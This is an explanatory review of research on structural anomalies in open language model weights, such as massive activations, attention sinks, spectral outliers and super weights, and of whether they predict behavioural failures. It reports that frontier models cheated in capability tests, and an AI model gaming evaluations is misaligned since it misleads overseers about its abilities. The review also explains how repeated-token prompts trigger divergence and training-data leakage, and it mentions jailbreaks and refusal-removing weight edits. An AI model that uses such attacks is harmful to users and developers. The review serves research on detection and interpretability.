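# Can structural weight anomalies in released models be linked to behavioural failures?

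## What counts as a weight anomaly, and how a link to behaviour is tested

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text using a fixed set of numbers, its weights. During training, an optimiser adjusts billions of these weights, a little at a time, until the predictions are good. Several developers, including Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and examine them. Much of what they contain looks like random noise by simple statistics, but some of it does not. Researchers have found single weights whose removal ruins a whole model, internal values thousands of times larger than the typical one, and vocabulary entries that were barely trained.

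A *structural anomaly* is a feature of a model's weights or activations that differs sharply from most comparable features or from a stated baseline. The term does not imply a fault. If some anomalies reliably accompanied bad behaviour, an inspector could use them to flag a bad model before anyone deployed it, so it matters how good the evidence for such links is.

### The parts of a transformer

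Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Meta's Llama family, whose design strongly influenced the Qwen and Mistral models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in an *embedding* table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary entry. In LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 coordinates. The token's vector is the starting value of its *hidden state*, which runs through the whole model.

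A stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-2-7B, then revises the hidden state. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block takes the hidden state h, rescales it to a standard length, computes an update F and adds the update to what was there:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{norm}(h))$$

Each block only adds to the hidden state, so a huge value from an early block stays there until a later block adds its opposite.

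*Attention* moves information between tokens. Two weight matrices, query (Q) and key (K), are used to score each token against itself and every earlier token. The block converts each token's scores into proportions that sum to one and mixes the tokens' value vectors, which come from a matrix V, in those proportions. An output matrix O then converts the mixture into an update. Much of the attention often goes to a nearly meaningless first token, called an *attention sink*. The *feed-forward block* processes one token at a time. Two matrices each expand the hidden state to three or four times its width, the block multiplies the results coordinate by coordinate, and the *down-projection* matrix returns the product to the original width. The down-projection's output goes directly into the hidden state, so an oversized entry in that matrix can have a disproportionate effect.

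After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a probability for every vocabulary entry. *Perplexity* measures how badly these probabilities fit real text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, while a model that gives equal probability to every entry in a vocabulary of 32,000 has a perplexity of 32,000.

### Outlier features, massive activations and kurtosis

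Each number in a hidden state is an *activation*. The example below shows made-up hidden states for three tokens and four coordinates, with two different oddities.

| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.3 | 8.1 | 1,900 | −0.2 |
| cat | −0.4 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| sat | 0.2 | 9.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Coordinate 2 is an *outlier feature* because it is much larger than its neighbours at every token. The 1,900 in coordinate 3 is a *massive activation*, a large value that appears at only one token in an otherwise unremarkable coordinate.

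Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, set thresholds for both massive activations and outlier features. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B the largest one they list is 2,622, against a median of 0.2. For outlier features they use a rule from Tim Dettmers and colleagues (2022), under which a coordinate must exceed 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 test sequences. Ten coordinates in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B met this rule. Massive activations occurred in none of those coordinates, so the two phenomena are separate in these models.

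*Kurtosis* condenses the lopsidedness into one number. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first compute the typical size s of each of the d coordinates over many inputs (the root of the mean square), then take

$$\text{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

Four coordinates of sizes 1, 1, 1, 1 give a kurtosis of 1, the minimum. Sizes 1, 1, 1, 10 give about 3.8, close to the maximum of 4, which one coordinate reaches when it dwarfs all the others. The ceiling equals the number of coordinates, so a real model has room for values in the thousands. (The textbook version subtracts the mean first and gives 3 for a normal distribution, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

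An anomaly such as high kurtosis can be a by-product of a design choice and unrelated to how well the model predicts text. He et al. trained two models of 1.2 billion weights on the same books, one with the usual normalisation steps and one with a block redesigned to work without them. Both reached a perplexity of 13.9, but the redesigned model's kurtosis was lower by up to four orders of magnitude.

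### Singular values, the spectrum and a random baseline

Weights need a different description, because a matrix's effect depends on all its entries together. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged. These factors, 3 and 1, are the matrix's *singular values*. The *spectrum* of a weight matrix W is the set of eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values, or 9 and 1 in this example. A large eigenvalue corresponds to a direction that the layer amplifies strongly.

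How large is suspiciously large? The usual yardstick is the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result of 1967 about matrices of pure noise. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, state it for a matrix with N rows and M columns, N at least as large as M, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Write Q for the ratio N/M and divide WᵀW by N. As the matrix grows, the eigenvalues then fill an interval with the edges

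$$\lambda_{\pm} = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm Q^{-1/2}\right)^2$$

With σ² = 1, the upper edge is 4 for a square matrix and 2.25 for a matrix with four times as many rows as columns. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates slightly around the edge, but these fluctuations are too small for noise of this kind to produce an eigenvalue of 30.

Training moves weight matrices away from the law for random matrices. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, followed Pythia, a small open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Its matrices matched the law at the start. By the end, a value matrix deep in the network had developed strong outliers, while the attention-output matrix next to it had stayed close to random. The directions outside the random range also overlapped with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs, which supports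 reading them as learned content. Larger models depart further from the law. Martin and Mahoney, in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), found that some older and smaller networks fit it, or fit it apart from a few spikes, whereas modern ones had heavy tails with no clean edge. The steepness of such a tail, the *tail exponent*, has since become a measure in its own right.

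Applying the law requires a value for σ², and the number of outliers depends heavily on how it is estimated. In block 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, Staats and colleagues used each matrix's own variance and found the attention-output matrix within the random range. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 1,490 outliers per layer among the 4,096 singular values of the same type of matrix in the closely related LLaMA-3-8B. They estimate σ² from the median squared singular value, and for a square matrix their formula puts the edge at twice that median. In a purely random square matrix, the true edge is about six times the median. About 31% of the squared singular values in such a matrix exceed twice the median, so their method would find most of that number of outliers in a random matrix of the same size.

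### An essential structure that looks like a defect

Dewage and colleagues also set to zero all 112,458 singular values above their low threshold in Mistral-7B's four attention matrices, about a third of the total. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, fell from 0.814 to 0.256. Its score on MMLU, a broad four-choice knowledge exam, fell from 0.627 to 0.269. Chance is 0.25 on both. Treating these departures from the random law as damage and removing them would therefore have ruined a sound model.

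Models can also depend on ordinary singular values. Removing an equal number of values from below the line lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score by only 5 points on HellaSwag but by 13 on MMLU. Dewage and colleagues did not run this control on Mistral-7B. In LLaMA-3-8B, zeroing 7,013 below-line values in the V matrices lowered MMLU from 0.660 to 0.254. The statistical outliers therefore overlap with the values a model depends on, but neither set contains the other.

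### Three kinds of measure

A *static measure* is computed from the weights alone, without prompts or training data. This suits downloaded models, since their developers seldom release the training data. Spectra are static measures, and so are *correlation traps*, which are eigenvalues that remain outside the random bulk after a layer's entries are shuffled. Prakash and Martin use correlation traps as a possible sign of overfitting.

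A *forward-pass measure* requires running the model on an input, and the choice of input can affect the result. Outlier features and massive activations are both measured this way. Massive activations are not weights, but in LLaMA-2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them to the feed-forward block of an early layer, whose down-projection has abnormally large entries. Those entries can be read directly from the model file, but the activation of 2,000 appears only when the model processes a suitable token.

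Looking for the largest weights without running the model was not enough to find critical ones in tests by Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), reported in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They picked weights by size in five models, and zeroing those weights had no measurable effect. In five other models, zeroing single weights at positions that earlier researchers had located by their activation spikes raised perplexity by orders of magnitude. The comparison is limited because the two methods were used on different models, and some of the first five may have no critical single weight.

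A *reference comparison* measures how a model differs from a trusted earlier version. If a weight changed from 0.50 to 0.53 while the typical weight moved by 0.001, the change is unusual even though neither value is. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's matrices from those of a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) and take the largest singular directions of the difference. They then run the model and look for inputs that cause unusual activity along these directions, so their method combines a reference comparison with a forward pass. When they applied the method to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base, detection ranged from perfect on some models to near random on others. A reference can therefore improve detection a great deal, but the inspector must have one and have reason to trust it.

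### Behavioural failure and low test accuracy

A *behavioural failure* is output that a model's training was meant to prevent or that is unfit for ordinary use. A model may help with a harmful request after a *jailbreak*, a prompt built to get around its training to refuse, or because someone edited its weights so that it no longer refuses. It may repeat a phrase endlessly, or produce nonsense after *quantization*, which stores its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data, also counts, though the output need not be unsafe or erratic.

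Low test accuracy is otherwise separate from behavioural failure. A weak model can get most chemistry questions wrong and still write fluently and refuse to help with a crime. Conversely, *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes models that fell into repetition loops after pruning (removing weights to cut costs), even where further training had restored some of their knowledge. A test with fixed answers can miss this fault.

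Researchers disagree about how closely safety is tied to general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues compared dozens of models in *Safetywashing* (2024) and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found little relation between capability and resistance to attack in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

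Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the benchmarks measure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the ability to tell dangerous from harmless transcripts of AI agents at work, which takes understanding, rises with MMLU scores (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). Resistance to jailbreaks hardly correlated with general knowledge in their first set of models (0.08). Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x22B have similar GPQA scores, 30% and 33%, but their safety scores were 0.89 and 0.24 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. That comparison needs some caution, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. High capability scores can also mislead, because they may reflect cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated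 in all of its capability tests. Evidence that a weight measure tracks accuracy is therefore not evidence that it is linked to unsafe conduct.

### Four grades of evidence

*Co-occurrence*, where a model that misbehaves also has an unusual structure, is the weakest grade of evidence. Outlier features and massive activations also appear in many well-behaved models, so co-occurrence is little more than a reason to investigate further.

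*Correlation across models* tests whether the anomaly grows as the misbehaviour does. The test can fail if a developer's choice of architecture or training recipe produces both the anomaly and the failure. It can also fail when there are too few models, as Wang and colleagues found when they compared scores on two safety benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.64 over seven models, apparently a clear trade-off, but +0.02 over 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out a single developer's models could move the 18-model correlation to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39, because models from one company are not independent cases. Studies of weight anomalies face the same problem.

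*Intervention* means changing the structure and observing the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their example. A correlation between certain activations and refusing supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports the claim that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions of the test. It does not yet show that the intervention has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. A good intervention also needs a control, such as removing an equal number of ordinary weights. If removing an anomaly breaks the model, the anomaly was important, but showing that it was harmful requires that removing it reduces the failure and leaves the model's other abilities roughly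 intact.

*Prediction on new models* is the grade that a screening test would need. The researcher fixes the measure and the threshold, applies them to models that played no part in finding the link, and only then looks at how those models behave. This also measures the *false positive rate*, the share of sound models that the test wrongly flags. Links found on one set of models often shrink at this stage. Among the first 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, more knowledgeable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.45. Among 19 models added later, the correlation was +0.07. Even 40 models were too few to settle whether the relation had really changed, because the uncertainty interval for the shift in correlation from the original set to the combined set included zero.

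## Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations occur in most of the open language models that researchers have examined, usually alongside attention sinks. If these activations caused bad behaviour, nearly every released model would be affected. Researchers have deleted them, held them constant and trained models that never develop them. Knowing where the activations come from resolves most of the apparent contradictions between the results.

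### How a huge value becomes an attention sink

In LLaMA-2-7B the process begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself because no tokens come before it. For that token, the attention block reduces to multiplication by a matrix that is the same in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this matrix turns the hidden state of almost any token towards one direction, s. When they put each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries in first position, 31,887 of them produced massive activations, though the same entries rarely did so later in a text. Across the models they tested, the entries that did not produce massive activations in first position were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

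The feed-forward block of the second layer then amplifies whatever points along s. This block multiplies two expanded copies of its input together, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For an affected coordinate k, the output is approximately

$$F_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where x is the normalised input and λₖ is a very large constant. A token that points ten times as strongly along s as another gets an output a hundred times as large. The size of λₖ comes from the oversized down-projection entries, which is also where researchers look for single weights whose removal ruins a model. Later blocks add amounts two or three orders of magnitude smaller, so the huge value persists until a feed-forward block near the end adds its opposite.

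Full stops and newlines can develop massive activations in the same way, because some early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves. The affected tokens vary by model. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in LLaMA-2-13B, but in Mistral-7B they also found them at words such as "and" and "of".

Before the next attention block, normalization rescales each hidden state to a standard length, which is 64 in LLaMA-2-7B (the square root of 4,096, its number of coordinates). Sun, Chen and colleagues list massive values of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 for this model. These are presumably one pair per token, since the model has two affected coordinates and, in a text with a full stop, two affected tokens. Rescaling turns both pairs into about 55 and 33, although the second pair started less than a third as large. It also shrinks a typical coordinate of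 0.2 in the first token to 0.004. The attention block therefore receives nearly the same vector from both tokens, with almost nothing left of the words themselves.

Because the first token's vector is constant, its key is constant too. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the first token gets a higher score. A moderate lead is enough to draw most of the attention, because the block exponentiates the scores before normalising them. A token that scores 7 points above each of 99 others takes 92% of the attention.

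The value vector of a sink token is also nearly constant, and often small. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) therefore interprets attending to the sink as a way for a head to do almost nothing. A head's attention proportions must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and the sink receives what is left over.

### Deleting the values and holding them constant

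Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations in a 2024 study. They set these activations to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run normally. In LLaMA-2-7B, this meant changing at most four values in a text. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and the average score on five reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. In LLaMA-2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm.

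"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" then set each massive activation to its average over 100 texts instead. LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47, and its test score moved from 68.95% to 68.94%. The model depends on the value being present, but the value carries almost no information about the text, so it acts like the constant b in y = ax + b.

If models develop massive activations because they need a constant, giving them one should make these activations unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models, one of which had an extra learnable key and value vector in each attention head. That model performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. The researchers did not try this on a large model.

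The zeroing result shows that these models fail badly if something corrupts the massive activations, as quantization can. But nothing in ordinary use sets them to zero, and their constant value is harmless in itself.

### Whether massive activations cause the sinks

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause attention sinks in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The norm of that token's hidden state is normally at least a hundred times that of the others, but after the removal it stayed within twice theirs. They counted a head as having a sink if at least 30% of its attention went to the first token on average. Between 85% and 100% of heads in the affected layers had sinks before the change, and none did afterwards. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations build up in more than one layer, and removing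 a single contribution had only a partial effect.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a different conclusion by training models of 7 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, with different kinds of normalisation. The usual design normalises the input of each block. Some of their alternatives also normalise the output, and others replace normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately.

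| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input of each block (usual design) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Input and output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Squashing function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation in the third model is below 100, so it has no massive activations by the definition of Sun, Chen and colleagues. Its attention sinks are nearly as common as in the usual design, and its perplexity is slightly better.

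The two results are compatible. Llama 3 8B had already learned to use massive activations to create its sinks, so its heads had no other way to create them once the activations were removed. A model that cannot form large values during training learns another way to produce the same attention pattern. Massive activations therefore cause sinks in some trained models, but sinks can form without them.

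Clamping experiments show that existing models also differ in whether their attention sinks depend on massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports the effect of forcing the three most massive coordinates to zero or to a typical value at every layer. In Llama-3-8B, the average share of attention going to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. In GPT-2 it hardly changed (0.547 to 0.550), and in Pythia-410m it rose from 0.640 to 0.713. Yet all three models became far worse at predicting text. Even the smallest increase in loss corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 45 to about 4,000, whereas clamping random coordinates had little effect. GPT-2 and Pythia must therefore depend on the massive coordinates for something other than the sink. The sample was only eight sequences, but effects this large are unlikely to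 be due to sampling error.

GPT-2's sink has a different origin. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces it to two learned components, a constant that the model adds to every query and a vector that marks the first position and is enlarged by the first feed-forward block. Giving the first token the second position's marker reduced the sink to 3% of its normal strength. Zeroing the parts of the key matrices that read the three most massive coordinates left 65% of it, while Li's clamping left all of it. The two studies therefore disagree about how much the massive coordinates contribute in GPT-2, but most of the sink survived both the zeroing and the clamping. Many newer models develop sinks without either component, so a finding about sinks in one model family may not carry over to another.

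### What the size of the anomaly depends on

Training settings strongly affect how large massive activations become. One such setting is *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues switched it off, the largest activation grew from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity worsened only from 10.1 to 10.4 and sinks became less common. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) varied weight decay in a small model with 51 million weights. The peak activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak.

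They also compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random training seed. The three largest activations at the sink were in coordinates 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. Large differences between two models in the magnitudes or positions of their massive activations could therefore reflect only an optimiser setting or a random seed.

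### Weakening a sink and removing it

Sinks might be useful but stronger than necessary. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, examined this in Qwen3-4B, whose massive activation appears in a single early layer at the first token. In every later layer, just before the attention block, they zeroed the share of that token's coordinates that normalization amplifies most. This weakened the sink without eliminating it.

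The model's average over five knowledge and reasoning tests was 64.43 before the change. Zeroing between 10% and 70% of the coordinates gave averages from 64.63 to 64.91, and zeroing all of them gave 37.89. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with all the coordinates zeroed from the start, the average was 62.24. So most of the damage from sudden removal disappears if the model can adapt, much as it did in the models trained with other kinds of normalization.

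The effect on refusals was larger than this half-point gain. In a version fine-tuned for safety, zeroing 70% of the coordinates raised the score on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, from 66.2 to 74.0. The score on Sorry-Bench, where lower means less help with harmful requests, fell slightly from 3.18 to 2.74. Fine-tuning with the coordinates fully zeroed, however, raised the Sorry-Bench score to 10.45. These figures suggest that the strength of a sink can affect refusals, though they come from one model and a method that alters more than the sink.

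### Massive activations and adversarial robustness

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's answer wrong. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations make networks more resistant to these perturbations. If they are right, the anomaly is linked to better behaviour.

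Their argument is about the points at which neurons switch on and off. In the simplest kind of network, a neuron computes w·x + b from its input x, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs for which w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary. While an input and its perturbed version lie on the same side of every boundary, the network applies the same linear formula to both, so the perturbation has no abrupt effect. The distance from an input to a neuron's boundary is

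$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

For a neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) and bias 0, the input (0.5, −0.3) lies 0.06 from the neuron's boundary, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can cross it. If the first coordinate were 100 instead of 0.5, the distance would be 59.76, and no small perturbation could reach the boundary.

Fahradyan and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a whole layer. Suppose that coordinate k dominates the input, so that all the other coordinates together have a length below η|xₖ| for some small η. Suppose also that every neuron gives coordinate k enough weight, meaning that |wₖ| exceeds η times the length of its remaining weights, written w₋ₖ. Then the input is more than a distance δ from every boundary whenever

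$$|x_k| > \frac{\delta\lVert w\rVert + |b|}{|w_k| - \eta\lVert w_{-k}\rVert}$$

holds for every neuron. The reason is that the dominant coordinate contributes |wₖ||xₖ| to w·x, and the others can cancel only a small part of it. For a neuron with weights of total length 1, a weight of 0.05 on coordinate k and b = 0, with η = 0.01, a value of 2.5 is enough to keep the boundary more than 0.1 away.

A second theorem extends the guarantee across the network's layers. A perturbation can grow by a factor of up to 1 + α at each layer, where α measures how strongly the layers amplify, so the required value grows by the same factor from each layer to the next. With α = 1 and 12 layers, the required value would be about 2,000 times as large for the last layer as for the first.

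The guarantee is weaker for real language models. In a layer with thousands of neurons, some probably give coordinate k almost no weight, which violates the second assumption. The theorems also leave out attention and normalization. Normalization caps every coordinate before it reaches the neurons, so a huge value can no longer push the input arbitrarily far from a boundary. A huge value might still protect the model, because normalization then divides by a greater length and so also shrinks the perturbation, but this does not follow from the theorems.

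The experiments do not depend on these assumptions. Fahradyan and colleagues measured *local complexity*, the number of boundaries that cut through a small neighbourhood of an input as it passes through the network. They tracked it during training, along with the sum of the three largest activations and the accuracy under attack, in image classifiers and in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. In a simple network trained to recognise handwritten digits, ordinary accuracy levelled off first. Later, the large activations grew, local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. These three changes also occurred together in the other networks and in Pythia 160M and Pythia 1.4B. They happened earlier in training in the Pythia models, which Fahradyan and colleagues attribute to the much larger dataset.

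Many things change together during training, so the researchers also zeroed the largest activations in finished models. They reported *consistency*, the share of predictions, right or wrong, that stay the same under attack.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT Tiny (images) | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
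| | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

In all three models, zeroing the largest activations brought the boundaries closer and made predictions easier to change, while zeroing random ones did little. This is fair evidence that large activations keep inputs away from the boundaries, but weaker evidence that they cause robustness, because zeroing them also seriously reduced ordinary accuracy. A model damaged in any way may score several answers almost equally, so that a small perturbation changes its prediction. The random control does not rule this out, because it hardly reduced accuracy. A better control would reduce accuracy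 by the same amount in some other way. The image model is the most convincing case, because it lost only about a sixth of its accuracy but nearly half its consistency.

The models trained by Sun, Canziani and colleagues would allow a cleaner test of whether massive activations protect against perturbations, because their perplexities are almost equal while their largest activations range from 92 to 3,818. If massive activations do protect, the usual design should withstand an attack better than the others.

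These results also cover only a narrow kind of robustness. In the language models, the attack changes the token embeddings directly, by tiny amounts (a perturbation size of 0.001 in the training curves for Pythia 160M). A user who types a prompt can only swap one token for another, which moves the embedding much further and only to certain points. Even the intact Pythia 160M kept only 6.64% of its predictions under attack, so it had little robustness to lose. The results don't show that a model with larger activations resists jailbreaks better.

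The study also uses the term "massive activation" differently from Sun, Chen and colleagues. Fahradyan and colleagues found the large values at every token in the GPT and Pythia models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. A coordinate that is large at every token is closer to an outlier feature. The researchers suggest that this pattern helps because a language model makes a prediction at every token, and each prediction needs its own protection. LLaMA-2 has massive activations at only one or a few tokens, and it is not yet known whether they make the model more robust.

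### When repeated tokens look like the first token

Attention sinks contribute to one known failure. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word, could start producing unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in open models.

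The fault comes from how a model recognises the first token. LLaMA-2 has no direct signal for absolute position. Many of its first-layer attention heads give a token a low score for attending to itself, so tokens normally attend to earlier ones. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends to itself, which produces a signal that later layers can use. Strictly speaking, the first layer detects a token that has received information only from itself.

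A long run of identical tokens produces the same mark. Attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. Position affects only the weights, so it makes no difference when the vectors are equal. Any instruction before the run still contributes, but its share of the attention shrinks as the run gets longer. Yona and colleagues prove that the model's representation of the last repeated token approaches that of the token alone as the number of repetitions goes to infinity. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer's outputs for the two were already close after 500 repetitions.

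In the second layer of LLaMA-2-7B, where the massive activations arise, Yona and colleagues identified two feed-forward neurons that write the large values at the first token. The same neurons also respond to the repeated tokens. The hidden states of these tokens then have norms nearly as large as the first token's, later layers treat them as attention sinks, and the model stops repeating as requested. Four models showed the same pattern, each with one or two such neurons in an early layer. Creating the false sinks took 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in a Mistral-7B model and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B.

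Two interventions support this explanation. Zeroing the neurons sharply reduced the norm of the hidden states at both the first token and the repeated ones, which shows that the same mechanism operates at both. Zeroing does not fix the failure, however, because it also removes the attention sink that the model needs. The second intervention, a patch, leaves a neuron's activation unchanged at the first token and holds it at an ordinary level everywhere else. With the patch, a LLaMA model that had earlier drifted from repeating a word into a passage about American history kept repeating the word.

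The patch had little effect on other abilities. Across five benchmarks, LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. Mistral's fell on all five, by between 0.48 and 1.11 points, and LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which seems right for LLaMA-2, but Mistral may have become slightly worse. Of the experiments on massive activations and sinks, this one comes closest to showing that a structure contributes to a failure, because correcting the structure reduced the failure without much change to the model's other abilities.

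Blocking prompts with long repetitions would not prevent all false sinks. In LLaMA-2, each of several first-layer heads handles its own group of tokens, and a sequence of different tokens from one group can also create false sinks. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often such sequences make a model diverge.

The evidence for the last step, from false sinks to leaked training data, is thin. In one example, after 50 repetitions of a short word, Pythia-12b wrote a passage on 3D printing that resembles a web page in its public training data but does not copy it word for word. Yona and colleagues say they do not know how sinks lead to leakage. Some tokens create no false sink in LLaMA-2 however often they are repeated, and the behaviour of the first attention layer described here was specific to that model. The patch also does not fix the underlying weakness, because any transformer of this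 kind has trouble telling very long repetitions apart.

Static measures would be of little use for detecting this fault, because the neurons behind it also build the normal sink. Finding them in a model's weights shows only that the model works in the usual way. An inspector would learn more by running the model on many different tokens, each repeated many times, and recording where the hidden state's norm grows to match the first token's.

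## Single weights whose removal ruins a model

Massive activations come out of a down-projection matrix, and in several models a single entry of that matrix produces most of their size. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call such an entry a *super weight*, a parameter whose removal destroys a model's ability to produce coherent text. They found one among the nearly seven billion weights in Llama-7B.

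### Finding the weight in one forward pass

Each coordinate of a down-projection's output y is a sum over the coordinates of its input x, weighted by the entries of the matrix W:

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_k$$

In Llama-7B this sum has 11,008 terms, most of them small. If one input is very large and the weight that multiplies it is also large, their product dominates the sum. To use made-up numbers, an input of 400 and a weight of 1.5 add 600 to an output that would otherwise be near zero. The position of the spike in the input then gives the weight's column k, and the position of the spike in the output gives its row j.

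Yu and colleagues ran Llama-7B on one prompt and recorded the largest input and output of every down-projection. Both spiked in the third layer, the input at coordinate 7003 and the output at coordinate 3968. Together, these coordinates identify one of the 45 million weights in that layer's down-projection matrix. A model can have several super weights, so the method is to set each one found to zero and rerun the model until the large activations have mostly gone.

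Most of the models examined had between one and three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had six. Nearly all are in the first few layers, though OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also has one in layer 24 of 32. The super weights in the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B are at the same coordinates as in the base models, so fine-tuning does not seem to move them.

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) looked for the rows of the two expanding matrices that produce the huge inputs. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, their top-ranked row has the same number as an input coordinate on Yu and colleagues' list (7890, 7678, 7310 and 808, respectively), so the two methods agree.

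### Llama-7B with the weight set to zero

Yu and colleagues zeroed Llama-7B's super weight. As a control, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight. They measured perplexity and the average score on seven tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average score | LAMBADA | Perplexity (WikiText-2) |
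| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.11 | 73.51 | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14 | 0.52 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22 | 69.88 | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.09 | 12.79 | 721 |

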